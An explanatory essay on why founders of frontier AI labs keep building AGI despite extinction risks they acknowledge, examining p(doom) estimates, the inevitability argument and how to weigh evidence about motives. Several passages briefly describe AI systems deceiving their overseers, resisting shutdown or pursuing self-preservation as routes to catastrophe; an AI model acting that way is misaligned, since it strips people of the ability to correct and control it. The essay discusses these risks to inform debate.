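# Why the founders of frontier AI labs build AGI despite the risks they acknowledge: inevitability, identity and legacy

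## The people who lead frontier labs and what they say about the danger

Several founders of leading AI companies have said publicly that the technology could end human life, yet they continue to build it. Sam Altman wrote in February 2015 that superhuman machine intelligence was "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity", and that December he helped found OpenAI. Dario Amodei, who runs its rival Anthropic, has put the chance of a civilization-scale catastrophe at 10 to 25 percent. In a September 2026 *Fortune* column, *AI leaders are warning the race is dangerous*, Umoh described such people as fearing the race they are trying to win. Critics' explanations for their conduct range from sober reasoning about rivals to self-deception and greed, and the founders have explanations of their own.

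Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches or exceeds people at nearly all intellectual work. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that expects AGI development to end in disaster, describes the leading companies' stated goal in its position paper *The Problem* (2024) as AI "general enough to do anything a human can do". Superintelligence is AI that far exceeds the best people at nearly all such work. Altman's 2015 phrase, "superhuman machine intelligence", means much the same. A frontier lab is a company that trains the most capable models of its time.

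The term p(doom) started as insiders' slang for a person's own estimate of the probability that AI causes human extinction or a comparable catastrophe. There are no past cases from which to calculate it. "Doom" is also loosely defined. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment*, a news report from September 2026, lists several routes to it, from biological weapons designed with AI's help to systems that deceive their overseers and resist shutdown. Inside a lab, according to the same report, 10 percent can be shorthand for "enormous uncertainty about unprecedented technology".

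### The founders and their companies

Demis Hassabis and Shane Legg co-founded DeepMind in London in 2010, and Google bought it four years later. Hassabis was a neuroscientist and former game designer, and Legg was a New Zealand-born computer scientist who had written his doctoral thesis on superintelligent machines. OpenAI followed in December 2015. Slate Star Codex's *Should AI Be Open?* (2015), a skeptical blog post from the week after the announcement, names Altman, then head of the start-up investor Y Combinator, and Elon Musk, of Tesla and SpaceX, as OpenAI's co-chairs. The other co-founders included Greg Brockman, former chief technology officer of the payments company Stripe, and Ilya Sutskever, a leading researcher from Google.

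People who left OpenAI started three more companies. Amodei, who trained in physics and biology and had directed research at OpenAI, founded Anthropic with a group of colleagues. Musk left OpenAI's board in 2018 and later set up xAI. Sutskever left in 2024 and co-founded Safe Superintelligence.

| Company | Founded | Founders discussed here | Leader in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepMind (now Google DeepMind) | 2010 | Hassabis, Legg | Hassabis |
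| OpenAI | 2015 | Altman, Brockman, Sutskever, Musk | Altman, with Brockman as president |
| Anthropic | 2021 | Amodei | Amodei |
| xAI | 2023 | Musk | Musk |
| Safe Superintelligence | 2024 | Sutskever | Sutskever |

### Early warnings, 2011 to 2015

Some of the starkest statements predate the large investments in AI. Legg gave his in 2011, a year after DeepMind's founding, in written answers to the web forum LessWrong. NZEDGE's *In the Head of AI Scientist Shane Legg* recounts that the interviewer asked for the probability of human extinction "as a result of badly done AI". Legg replied that extinction would probably come eventually, with technology playing some part, and that the useful question was how soon. He put the chance of extinction within a year of something like human-level AI at "Maybe 5%, maybe 50%", and doubted that anybody had a good estimate. He ranked AI as his top risk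 for the century, with an engineered pathogen close behind, and worried that companies or governments might panic in secret and start an arms race.

The range of 5 to 50 percent has since become famous, but people usually quote it without the words "badly done". *Making Sense of the Death Race*, an online supplement to Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, quotes it as Legg's probability of extinction. Given the wording of the question, it is better read as the probability of extinction if the builders get AI wrong, which leaves open how likely Legg thought that was.

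Amodei was more doubtful that year. The charity evaluator GiveWell (2011) published a conversation in which another participant compared work on AI risk to defusing a bomb. Amodei answered that the comparison assumed "too much concreteness and understanding of the situation". He said there might or might not be a bomb, and if there was one, it might look very different from what people expected. He accepted the case for caution about dangerous possibilities but objected to how confidently others described the danger.

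Altman's two-part post of 2015, which *Sam Altman's 2015 Blog Posts Machine Intelligence* reprints in full, is the fullest early argument about the danger from any of the founders. Altman reasoned that a system pursuing almost any goal could use resources that people now use, and might wipe people out without caring about them either way, much as people wash bacteria off their hands. He noted that programs often reach their goals in ways their makers did not predict, and that self-preservation would help with many goals, whether or not anyone asked for it. Because software that improves itself could speed up its own progress, development might look slow and then "go vertical". He wrote that it might not be possible for humanity to survive.

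Altman also thought such a machine could solve many of humanity's serious problems, but he wrote that this was "not the default case". He wanted governments to monitor the companies involved, require safeguards such as computers with no network connection, and pay for safety research. At the end he thanked several people for reading drafts, "especially Dario". This was Dario Amodei, who would later head Anthropic, a rival to Altman's OpenAI, though neither company existed at the time.

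That June, Altman said in an on-stage interview that AI would probably end the world, but that there would be "great companies" before that happened. Critics have quoted the remark ever since. In *Sam Altman Investing in ‘AI Safety Research’*, Galef (2015) relays it from a *Business Insider* report. It sounds like a joke, but it is hard to tell from print how seriously he meant it. In the same interview, he said that if he were President Obama, he would commit perhaps $100 billion to AI safety research.

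### Estimates and the 2023 statement

In a 2023 interview, Amodei gave his best-known estimate, a 10 to 25 percent chance that something goes "quite catastrophically wrong on the scale of human civilization", and added that this left a 75 to 90 percent chance of everything going fine. In 2025, according to Axios, he gave a 25 percent chance of things going "really, really badly". Both phrases cover more than extinction. Shontell (2026), in *Sam Altman addresses AI doomsday fears in new interview*, reports that Musk's estimate has hovered between 10 and 20 percent. In June 2025 Musk said that AI would most likely be good for humanity, that he had somewhat reconciled himself to the possibility that it would not, and that even then he would "at least like to be alive to see it happen".

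Hassabis has avoided putting a number on the risk, though he told the podcaster Lex Fridman in 2025 that it was above zero and probably not negligible. In a *Guardian* interview quoted in *Making Sense of the Death Race*, Sutskever said that unless people program the first AGIs correctly, natural selection will favor systems that put their own survival first. In his account, such systems would be "too powerful" but would not hate people.

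These figures estimate different risks, so they shouldn't be averaged. Legg was asked about extinction from badly done AI, and he narrowed the question to the first year after something like human-level AI. Amodei was talking about any civilization-scale disaster, with no condition or date. But the figures are all large. *Making Sense of the Death Race* notes that bridge engineers generally aim for a probability of serious structural failure below 1 in 100,000 over fifty years. Ten percent is ten thousand times that. The comparison is a little unfair, because the bridge figure rests on long experience and the AI figure on intuition, but an engineer with so little experience would normally have to prove the design safe before building it.

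Other people who work on the problem see a similar danger. Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize for research behind modern AI, has estimated the chance of extinction at 10 to 20 percent. Evan Hubinger, who leads a team at Anthropic that works on making AI act as its makers intend, puts it above 10 percent within a decade.

In May 2023 Hassabis, Altman, Amodei, Legg and Sutskever signed a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI "should be a global priority", alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit in San Francisco, drafted it. Their signatures are good evidence that they were willing to publicly treat extinction as a real possibility. Signing committed them to very little else, since the statement contains no probability and no promise to slow down. Two months later Sutskever and a colleague announced a new OpenAI team for controlling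 superintelligence, and conceded that nobody yet knew how to steer such a system or keep it from going rogue.

The tone then lightened for a while. In an autumn 2023 interview, Altman said he did not think "we're all going to go extinct", and his September 2024 essay on the coming "Intelligence Age" did not mention extinction. The next month, Amodei published a long essay on the good that AI could do. He later explained in *The Adolescence of Technology* (Amodei, 2026) that people needed something inspiring to fight for. In that essay, published in January 2026, he returned to the dangers and called the period ahead a rite of passage "both turbulent and inevitable". He also attacked "doomerism", by which he meant the belief that doom is certain and, more broadly, a quasi-religious way of thinking about risk.

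### The statements of autumn 2026

In September 2026 Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had worked at OpenAI and Anthropic, resigned from Anthropic and accused the frontier labs of "gambling with our lives" in a post that drew more than 110 million views. Reporters then asked the founders directly about his accusation.

Altman told *Fortune* that no gamble with humanity was acceptable, and that he would have no problem standing up to his investors if he had to pause or stop development. Reuters' *OpenAI's Altman Won't Do IPO This Year, Calls AI Extinction Risk 'Unacceptable'* (2026) reports that he called even a 10 percent risk of extinction by the end of the decade "unacceptable". Asked whether the risk was 10 percent, he replied that he did not know how anyone could make such an estimate. His answers leave unclear what would make him stop, since he rejects a level of risk that he does not know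 how anyone could estimate.

Amodei gave his answer in two essays. In the first, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), he named loss of control, cyberattacks, bioterrorism and economic disruption as the main risks, and called for slower progress in capabilities. But he argued that not building AI at all would deprive people of its benefits or leave it to authoritarian powers. His reasons are partly personal, since his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later.

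The second essay, Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), helps explain how to read his own p(doom) of 10 to 25 percent. Amodei wrote that the chance of disaster depends on what developers and governments do, and that with the right choices they can make it "very small". He thinks people are wrong to imagine the building of AI as a roll of "grim cosmic dice" with fixed odds. He added that Anthropic would stop if he ever came to believe that nobody could build AI safely. On this account, a p(doom) is largely a forecast of what people will do, and a careful builder might hope to lower it by taking part. Much of the dispute about the founders is over whether taking part does lower it.

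On November 30, within hours of Amodei's second essay, Altman and Brockman published OpenAI's statement *People must remain in control of the future* (Landymore, 2026, *Sam Altman Says He's Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast*). They wrote that if building superintelligence meant giving up human control of the future, they would choose not to build it at all. They asked every frontier lab to make the same commitment (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*). But they also called it "imperative to continue building smarter AI". They gave the same reason for both positions, that AI should empower people and leave them in charge.

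### Executives who do not talk this way

Many of the most powerful people in technology have dismissed the idea that the industry is risking human extinction, including some whose companies train large models or sell the chips for them. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, asked in 2016 whether fear of an AI takeover was valid or hysterical, chose "more hysterical". Satya Nadella of Microsoft told *Wired* in June 2023 that he was "not at all worried about AGI showing up, or showing up fast". Jensen Huang, whose company Nvidia makes most of the chips that train advanced AI, compared the technology to a microwave oven in a *New Yorker* profile that November.

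Leaders who acknowledge the danger and those who dismiss it do not divide neatly by company. Microsoft's chief technology officer, Kevin Scott, signed the 2023 statement. Sundar Pichai, the chief executive of Google and so Hassabis's superior, said in April 2023 that the downside of AI was that humanity might at some point lose control of it. People who think the danger is imaginary have nothing to explain when they build AI. The puzzle concerns a smaller group, most of whom were worried about AI before they ran companies.

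There are several possible explanations for why founders build AGI despite the risks they acknowledge, and more than one may be true of the same person. According to the inevitability argument, AGI will arrive whatever any one person or company does, so abstaining achieves nothing. The replacement argument is that someone worse will build AGI if the founder does not, so the founder lowers the risk by building it. Founders also say that the benefits, above all in medicine, are too great to give up. Psychology offers self-justification, in which people come to believe that what they are already doing is right or harmless. Another explanation is founder identity, since someone who sees himself as the responsible maker of AGI cannot easily stop making it. The legacy motive is the wish to have a lasting effect or to be remembered. A few people in the field go further and hold the successor view,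 that AI could acceptably take humanity's place. Money and power might be reason enough on their own. The last explanation is selection, since people deterred by the danger did not start frontier labs.

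## What counts as evidence of a founder's motive

The founders have described the danger of AGI themselves, so ignorance cannot explain why they build it. The Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström, who considers the leading labs' work morally impermissible, starts from this point in *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything* (2025). He suggests four other explanations and thinks all of them contribute. In his account, people in the labs reason that if they don't build it, someone else will. They may also believe that humanity will be better off if their own company reaches superintelligence first. A macho company culture may convince them that they can solve the safety problem in time, and short-term market incentives push them to keep going.

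He kept this discussion brief because, he wrote, speculating about other people's psychology is "a fraught and potentially uncharitable exercise". He went ahead because these leaders are among the most powerful people in the world and are not always open about what drives them.

Häggström's evidence is thin in places. The belief that one's own company should build AGI first has the best support, because it fits the companies' history. In his account, DeepMind's founders wanted to create superintelligence for everyone's benefit, OpenAI's founders distrusted DeepMind, and the founders of Anthropic and then xAI distrusted OpenAI. As evidence that founders believe someone else will build AGI, he cites Altman's 2019 remark that "technology happens because it is possible". But that remark is about technology in general, and Altman could have made it while believing that his own choices mattered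 a great deal. Häggström also writes that quotations showing overconfidence and market pressure are easy to find, but he gives none.

### Motives, incentives and stated reasons

Häggström's explanations include both motives and incentives. A motive is what moves a person to act. If distrust of OpenAI moved Amodei and his colleagues to start Anthropic, then distrust was their motive, whatever they said at the time. An incentive is a reward or penalty in the person's situation. A lab that releases a better model sooner can expect more customers and investment, whether or not its founder cares about either. Showing that a founder had an incentive therefore does not show that it moved him.

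A stated reason is what a person says when someone asks why. Amodei has said that his father's death is one of his reasons for not giving up on AI. That could well be a motive too. People often say what moves them, so a stated reason is evidence of a motive, but not proof.

Some stated reasons also answer an accusation. *Accounts*, by the sociologists Scott and Lyman (1968), divides such reasons into justifications and excuses. In its example, a soldier who has killed in combat offers a justification if he accepts responsibility but says the men he killed were enemies who deserved it. He offers an excuse if he admits that killing is wrong but says he was following orders.

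Amodei's argument that abandoning AI would leave it to authoritarian powers is a justification, because he accepts that he is building AI and holds that doing so is right. Altman's 2019 remark would be an excuse if someone used it to answer the charge that building AGI is wrong, because it shifts responsibility from the builders to technology itself. Scott and Lyman list appeals to fate among the common kinds of excuse.

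People can offer an excuse and a justification together, but someone who says he had no real choice has trouble also taking credit for choosing well. A founder who thinks AGI is coming regardless still has to explain why he should be the one to build it.

An outsider's explanation is different again, and Häggström stresses that it does not automatically excuse anyone. He compares labs that point to their rivals and follow market incentives to players who always defect in a prisoner's dilemma, where each player does better by betraying the other, but if both do so, both end up worse off than if they had cooperated.

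### Reasons fitted to an audience

In 1940 the American sociologist C. Wright Mills proposed studying motives as a vocabulary. He argued that people explain themselves with reasons that their social circle recognizes and that help them get along with others. He did not think these reasons were simply descriptions of an inner cause of their actions. A researcher can then ask why a person gives a particular reason to particular people at a particular time.

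Scott and Lyman built on this idea. They called a statement that explains unexpected or improper behavior an "account", and observed that one audience may accept an account that another rejects. A drug user's account of his habit may satisfy his bohemian friends but not a court. The founders have to explain themselves to investors, legislators, the public and employees who worry about safety. They can stress different reasons to each group without lying to any.

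Some reasons for acting are unacceptable almost everywhere. In Scott and Lyman's example, an executioner may say he is doing his duty but not that he is attracted to killing. Founders face a milder constraint. They can say in public that building AGI is a heavy responsibility, but they would alarm people by saying they find the danger exciting. So if founders rarely mention excitement or ambition when they discuss the risk, we can infer little about whether they feel them.

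Accounts also fail when the harm is too serious for them. Scott and Lyman note that people might forgive someone who carelessly let a pet turtle drown, but would not so easily forgive the same carelessness with a baby. By this reasoning, anyone accused of risking human extinction will need to cite a very important reason in reply. The founders do cite such reasons, such as curing diseases and keeping AI out of the hands of dictators, but they would need to do so whether or not these reasons motivated them.

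Another excuse that Scott and Lyman describe is to admit that a bad outcome was possible but say that nobody could have calculated its probability. Altman's reply that he did not know how anyone could estimate a 10 percent risk of extinction is similar. But the reply is also reasonable, since there are no past cases to count, so it could be useful to him as an excuse and still be true.

Campbell (1991), in *Reexamining Mills on Motive*, argues that Mills tied vocabularies of motive too closely to social position and neglected their connection with a person's character. The AI industry offers some support for this. Musk, Amodei and Zuckerberg have all run companies that train large models, under many of the same pressures, yet they talk about the danger very differently.

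### How sincere people get their own motives wrong

A founder can be honest and still be mistaken about why he acted. *Telling More Than We Can Know*, a classic review by the psychologists Nisbett and Wilson (1977), presents evidence that people may have "little or no direct introspective access" to their higher mental processes, such as those behind a judgment or a choice.

In their best-known study, the researchers asked passersby to judge the quality of clothing items and say which they preferred. In one version the items were identical pairs of stockings. According to lecture slides from MIT OpenCourseWare, people chose the item on the far right much too often, although the researchers varied the order. People gave all sorts of reasons for their choice, but nobody mentioned position, and virtually everyone denied that it had any effect when the researchers asked about it directly.

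Nisbett and Wilson concluded that people asked to explain their behavior often answer as an observer would, with a plausible theory of why someone would do such a thing, rather than by looking inward.

Critics soon objected that Nisbett and Wilson had not clearly defined the processes that people supposedly cannot report, and a reanalysis of a related experiment found that its subjects did have some insight into their judgments. Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2006), in *How something can be said about Telling More Than We Can Know*, called Nisbett and Wilson's article perhaps the most cited in recent consciousness studies, but found no empirical research program that continued it.

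Philosophers disagree about what the stocking study shows. *Stranger than Fiction*, a paper on everyday confabulation, imagines three shoppers who all say they chose the brightest pair. Roberto has no idea what influenced him and makes up a reason. Sylvia saw the pair on the right as brighter, perhaps because of its position, so she gives her real reason even though the pair was no brighter than the others. Swati takes "why?" as a request to defend her choice and never tries to work out what caused it. *Telling Just What We Know* (2025) goes further and argues that skeptics have misidentified what introspection is supposed to be about in this case.

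Swati's case seems especially relevant to the founders. When a reporter asks one of them why he is building something that might kill everyone, the question is also an accusation, and he may answer with his best defense. That defense could be sincere and well argued even if he isn't trying to describe his motives.

More recent research gives more support to introspection. In a 2025 set of experiments, *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes*, people made choices such as which home to rent and then reported how they had chosen. Their reports were more accurate than observers' judgments, which were also fairly accurate. The researchers acknowledge that some of this advantage could come from people's memories of their past choices.

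Nisbett and Wilson wrote in their original article that people know their own emotions, evaluations and plans better than observers do. Skeptics often forget this point, according to *Testing the construct validity of competing measurement approaches to probed mind-wandering reports*. People go wrong mainly about causes, especially when the influence was subtle, surprising or long ago.

If a founder says that in 2015 he was afraid of what Google would do with AGI, that is good evidence that he was afraid. It is weaker evidence that fear alone made him start a company, since the appeal of the project or the admiration of his friends may also have influenced him.

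A founder who has given the same explanation in a hundred interviews may believe it more firmly than he did at the start, which is a reason to prefer early statements to late ones. *Beyond Cortical Signatures*, a 2026 review of consciousness research, describes experiments in which researchers secretly switched people's answers to a moral survey, which produced a lasting change in those people's own attitudes.

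### From private papers to hearsay

The table ranks the main kinds of evidence about motive from strongest to weakest. Statements rank higher if people made them before they had to defend themselves, or if others can check them.

| Evidence | What it can show | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Private papers from before a dispute | What someone told himself or close colleagues at the time | Letters have audiences too, and the surviving papers may be a selection |
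| Sworn testimony | Who said and did what, and when | The witness usually has a stake in the case |
| Founders' essays | The reasons a founder is willing to defend at length | The author writes for the public and has time to polish |
| Interviews | How a founder answers questions he did not choose | The question may suggest the answer |
| Biographers' interviews | What colleagues saw and heard | Readers usually cannot check the sources |
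| Hearsay | That a story is going around | Nobody can check the speaker, the wording or the context |

Private papers are the strongest evidence, but they still need careful reading. Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI made many of them public, including some about money and control. A co-founder trying to recruit someone by email has good reason to sound noble, and an angry one may sound more cynical than he is. Diaries avoid some of these distortions, though people also justify themselves in diaries.

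Early public statements can be nearly as useful. Legg's answers in 2011 and Altman's blog posts of February 2015 show that both men took the danger seriously before AI had made their companies valuable. But Altman's posts cannot show why he co-founded OpenAI ten months later, because someone who fears a technology might build it to make it safer, or for other reasons despite the fear.

Testimony under oath is most useful for establishing facts. The threat of a perjury charge may stop a witness from inventing a meeting, but it doesn't prevent honest mistakes, including the kind Nisbett and Wilson described. Essays are better for following an argument, and they sometimes contain commitments that readers can check later, such as Amodei's statement that Anthropic would stop if he came to believe nobody could build AI safely.

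A less obvious problem with interviews is that the interviewer can suggest an excuse. *Cooperative Accounts* (Poulson, Carter and Crowley, 2017) describes how game wardens in Virginia often did this for hunters, with remarks like "I know how excited you can get". In one encounter, a warden told a hunter with an untagged deer that he had to remember to tag it first thing. The hunter replied that he had not thought about the tag until he saw the warden. He may have been telling the truth, but the warden had made that answer easy. An interviewer who asks a founder whether China would get AGI first if his company stopped offers him an excuse in much the same way.

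Biographers can get around this by interviewing many people. The technology journalist Kevin Roose says his book *The AGI Chronicles*, published in October 2026, draws on more than 150 interviews with insiders at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. The publisher's description, in NetGalley's *The AGI Chronicles* (2026), also lists unpublished company documents and research memos. These sources are broad, and the documents provide a check on people's memories. But the 150 interviews may have been with fewer than 150 people, and many insiders have taken sides in the feuds that, according to WKNO's *In 'The AGI Chronicles,' Kevin Roose details the feuds* (2026), drive the race.

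It helps to separate what a biography's witnesses report from what its author concludes. According to the Australian Book Review, Karen Hao's *Empire of AI*, a critical history of OpenAI, describes Sutskever worrying aloud to colleagues that bad actors might cut off his hand and use it on a palm scanner to get at OpenAI's secrets. If the colleagues remembered correctly, this is good evidence that he feared bad actors getting the technology. In Scientific American's *OpenAI’s Secrets are Revealed in Empire of AI*, Hao also describes a "quasi-religious" belief in the industry that a kind of AI god will emerge and solve humanity's problems. This is her interpretation of many people's behavior, and the scene with Sutskever could be accurate even if her interpretation is wrong.

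A biography can also leave its subject's motives obscure. Häggström found that Altman comes across as "distant and opaque throughout" in Keach Hagey's 2025 biography, *The Optimist*.

### Tristan Harris's report of private conversations

One of the most striking descriptions of AI leaders' motives is hearsay. On November 27, 2025, Tristan Harris, a former Google design ethicist who now warns about AI, appeared on Steven Bartlett's podcast *The Diary of a CEO*. In the transcript published by Singju Post (2025), Harris says a friend interviewed many of the people at the very top of the AI companies and reported back to him and some others.

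According to the friend, when he pressed these people on why they were doing this, many of them fell back on saying that the outcome was determined, that digital life would inevitably replace biological life, and that this would be a good thing anyway. The friend added that at bottom they had an emotional desire to meet the most intelligent entity they had ever encountered. He said they found it thrilling "to start an exciting fire" and felt they would die either way.

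On the podcast, Harris repeated the friend's summary of what the executives had told the friend. Harris did not name the friend or the executives, or say how many of them gave these answers. The friend's phrase was "a lot of the tech people", which need not mean founders.

The summary also mixes two kinds of claim. The executives supposedly stated the three ideas themselves, but the desire to meet a superior mind and the thrill of the fire seem to be the friend's own diagnosis. Poulson and colleagues call someone's explanation of another person's behavior a "projected account", and point out that such accounts can be hostile or sympathetic. This one is fairly hostile. Even saying that people "retreat into" these ideas assumes that the ideas are evasions. It is just as possible that the friend's persistence got people to say what they really believed.

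Bartlett called the summary "the perfect description of the private conversations", but that adds little support because he had said earlier in the episode that he usually hears about such conversations secondhand. Harris is better placed to judge, since he says that he talks to people at the labs and that half of them are his friends. But he was urging the public to push back against the AI race, and the summary suited his case. The summary is a good reason to look for people who have said these things on the record, but it isn't enough to attribute any part of it to a particular founder.

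Harris then told a second story, about a co-founder of one of the most powerful AI companies. Someone had asked him what he would do given a 20 percent chance that everyone dies and an 80 percent chance of utopia. He supposedly answered that he would "clearly accelerate and go for the utopia". Harris's wording leaves it unclear whether he heard this from the co-founder or from someone else. Bartlett replied that a successful friend had told him almost word for word the same thing about a conversation with the founder of "maybe the biggest AI company in the world".

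Both men could be describing the same conversation, so this may not be independent confirmation. Neither named the co-founder, and the story gives no fair basis for guessing. The story is easier to check than the friend's summary because it describes one answer to one question, which a named witness or a recording could confirm.

Even if the story is accurate, the co-founder was saying what he would do if the risk were 20 percent, not estimating that it was. Häggström discusses the "Faust parameter", the computer scientist Scott Aaronson's term for the highest probability of extinction that a person would accept in order to go ahead with AI. Aaronson put his own at 2 percent. The co-founder's would be at least 20 percent, although people sometimes answer hypothetical questions in conversation more boldly than they would act.

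Harris linked the story to a remark he said Musk made on Joe Rogan's podcast, that Musk would prefer to be there if everything went off the rails. Harris called this "justifying racing to our collective suicide". Musk made a similar but milder statement on the record in 2025, when he said that if AI turned out badly, he would at least like to be alive to see it. This shows some acceptance of a terrible outcome, but Musk did not offer it as his reason for building AI.

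## The argument that AGI is inevitable

Altman made the inevitability argument in a private email to Musk on May 25, 2015, before he had an AI company to defend. He wrote that he had been thinking a lot about whether anyone could stop humanity from developing AI, and had concluded "almost definitely not". If it was going to happen anyway, he thought it would be good for "someone other than Google to do it first". He suggested that Y Combinator start a "Manhattan Project for AI", which would belong to the world through some sort of nonprofit but pay its staff like a start-up. Musk replied that it was "Probably worth a conversation", and OpenAI was founded that December. Internal Tech Emails' *Elon Musk and OpenAI* reprints both messages from the record of Musk's lawsuit.

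The email is good evidence of what Altman believed because of its date and because it was private. But he was also trying to interest a very rich man in a project, and he gave no reasons for his answer of "almost definitely not".

Altman made a similar point in the summer of 2019, at dinner with the journalist Cade Metz, days after Microsoft agreed to invest $1 billion in OpenAI. According to Metz's *New York Times* profile, reprinted in the NZ Herald (2023), Altman compared OpenAI to the Manhattan Project and paraphrased the project's scientific leader, Robert Oppenheimer: "Technology happens because it is possible." Garrison Lovely calls this a Silicon Valley mantra and disputes it in *Human-level AI is not inevitable* (2025), a *Guardian* column reposted by QOSHE.

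Altman seems to have had in mind Oppenheimer's remark that the deep things in science "are found because it was possible to find them". Nuclear fission fits that description, since researchers in several countries were close to discovering it in 1938. But turning it into a bomb took the United States about $2 billion and more than 100,000 workers. Germany, where chemists had discovered fission, never came near a bomb, although one was just as possible there.

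Musk made his version of the argument in June 2025. *Making Sense of the Death Race* quotes him as saying that he had been "dragging [his] feet" on AI and humanoid robots because he did not want to make *The Terminator* real. He said he then realized that "it's happening whether I do it or not", so he could be either a spectator or a participant, and he preferred to participate. Those two options leave out trying to stop or regulate the technology, as Musk had in March 2023 when he signed an open letter asking labs to pause training their largest models for six months.

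Amodei made the fullest statement of this argument in his January 2026 essay. He called the idea of stopping AI, or even slowing it substantially, "fundamentally untenable". He wrote that the recipe for powerful AI is so simple that its creation was probably inevitable once people had invented the transistor, and arguably once they had mastered fire. He expected that if one company held back, its competitors would build it "nearly as fast". If every company in the democracies stopped, he expected authoritarian countries to keep going, and he could not see how anyone would persuade them to stop.

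### The premises

Written out in full, the argument runs as follows.

1. It is possible to build AGI.
2. Many companies and governments want to build it.
3. Nobody can stop all of them.
4. So somebody will build it.
5. So nothing changes if I abstain.

Few people in this dispute deny that AGI is possible or that many organizations want it. They disagree mostly about whether anyone can stop all of these organizations. The claim that nobody can is almost certainly true if it means that no single company or government can stop all the others. It is much harder to show that they could not stop even by acting together, and only this stronger claim supports the conclusion that somebody will build AGI.

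Suppose five labs can build AGI, and the head of each says the other four would continue without him. All five could be right, yet they could still stop if they all agreed to. Altman's email and Musk's remark do not address the possibility of such an agreement. Amodei does, arguing that even an agreement among all the democracies would fail.

The step from "somebody will build it" to "nothing changes if I abstain" also treats four questions as one: whether AGI will come, when it will come, what form it will take, and who will build it. Someone who is certain that AGI will come can still affect the answers to the other three.

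A founder's decision to take part could matter enormously even if it changes the timing of AGI only slightly. If a company brought AGI forward by six months, and each additional year of safety research would have cut the risk of extinction by one percentage point, its founder would have added half a point to the risk. In a world of eight billion people, that is an expected 40 million deaths. These figures are invented. A founder who expects AGI to cure most diseases could do a similar calculation in favor of speed, since about 60 million people die every year.

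The table sorts the founders' statements by these four claims.

| Statement | Whether it comes | When | In what form | Who builds it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Altman, May 2015 | Almost certain | Not discussed | Open to some extent: a nonprofit could hold it for the world | Open, and preferably not Google |
| Musk, June 2025 | Certain, with or without him | Not discussed | Not discussed | Not discussed |
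| Amodei, April 2025 | Certain | Open only as to the order of inventions | Open | Not discussed |
| Amodei, January 2026 | Probably always inevitable | Open by a few years | Open | Open, between democracies and autocracies |
| Amodei, September 2026 | Autocracies will build it if democracies don't | Open, if developers cooperate | Open | Open |

Only Musk comes close to saying that his own choice makes no difference, but if he had always thought so, he would have had little reason to drag his feet as he did. Altman's plan assumed that he could make a difference. He told Musk that he could probably recruit many of the top 50 or so people in the field, and such a project might well have brought AGI closer as well as changing who got there first.

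In his April 2025 essay *The Urgency of Interpretability*, Amodei called the progress of the technology "inexorable" but said that people could change the order in which they build things, the uses they choose and the way they introduce AI to society. "We can't stop the bus, but we can steer it," he wrote. This position is consistent, but anyone who holds it can't defend their work by saying that their own actions don't matter. They have to show that they are steering the technology well and not also speeding it up.

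By September 2026 the founders were treating the speed of progress as a choice too. Berkowitz (2026), in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*, reported that the four biggest labs endorsed a slower pace within nine hours of one another on September 12. In January, Amodei had called a substantial slowdown untenable but allowed for "a slight moderation", so this was only a partial reversal. Huamani and Chan (2026), in *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety*, pointed out that any of the labs could in theory slow down whenever it liked, but the plans depend on the labs doing so together and, to some extent, on regulation.

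### Multiple discovery, falling costs and rival states

The oldest evidence for inevitability comes from the history of invention. In 1922 the sociologists William Ogburn and Dorothy Thomas published a list of 148 discoveries and inventions that two or more people had made independently. Newton and Leibniz both developed calculus, Darwin and Wallace arrived at natural selection, and Alexander Graham Bell and Elisha Gray filed papers for a telephone on the same day. Ogburn and Thomas concluded that once a culture has the necessary parts, someone is likely to combine them.

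In 1961 Robert Merton, another American sociologist, went further and argued that discoveries are normally made by more than one person independently. He and Elinor Barber had examined 264 such discoveries, of which 179 involved two discoverers and two involved nine. Merton also argued that many discoveries credited to one person look unique only because the others gave up when they heard that someone had beaten them to it.

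In September 2024 OpenAI released o1, a model trained to reason at length before answering, and four months later the Chinese company DeepSeek published a comparable model. OpenAI had already shown that the approach worked, so DeepSeek's discovery was not fully independent, but the short gap supports Amodei's claim that others would build AI nearly as fast.

Multiple discoveries are limited evidence that AGI is inevitable. Ogburn, Thomas and Merton could list only the discoveries that people had made, not those that people could have made but never did. Their cases show that removing one discoverer rarely prevents a discovery, but not that a determined effort to prevent one would fail, because hardly anyone was trying to prevent calculus. Leibniz also needed little more than pen and paper, while a frontier lab needs billions of dollars' worth of chips.

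A second, independent discovery can come long after the first. Gregor Mendel published his laws of heredity in 1866, and other biologists ignored them until 1900, when three reached similar results. If AGI were inevitable in the sense that someone would eventually build it, a decision not to build it could still delay it by decades.

As AI gets cheaper to build, its expense becomes a less reliable barrier. In 2024 Anson Ho and colleagues, working with the research group Epoch AI, estimated that better methods halve the computing power needed for a given level of language-model performance about every eight months. At that rate, a result that needs $100 million of computing today would need about $12.5 million in two years and less than $600,000 in five, even if chips did not improve. Many more companies could then afford what only a few can today, and an agreement among those few would not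 bind the rest. But this trend describes the cost of matching a result that someone has already achieved. Achieving it first costs much more, and if the leaders stopped, their followers would have less to copy.

Competition between states is the strongest part of the case for inevitability. Governments can keep secrets, subsidize a losing project for years and ignore foreign courts, and a government that believes AGI will decide the balance of power has a reason to do all three. Replying to Sharpe's (2025) essay *What if we just…didn't build AGI*, the AI risk researcher Carl Shulman argued that if the United States slowed down alone, its lead over China would shrink, and neither country would have much time for safety when the danger was greatest. He compared slowing down alone to NATO destroying all its nuclear weapons while Russia and China kept theirs. He supports international agreements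 to restrain AI and thinks both governments could rein in their own companies if they believed the danger was real.

Another commenter, Larks, thought Shulman's outcome was far from certain. China might respond to an American pause by pausing too, since it would feel less pressure to hurry. It might also slow down unintentionally, because it has been copying American models and smuggling in American chips. Or it might get so far ahead that it would have more time for safety than anyone has now. Shulman granted some of this but still expected the gap to close. Neither had data to settle the question, which matters because an American founder who expects a pause to slow China too has much less reason to think AGI is coming regardless.

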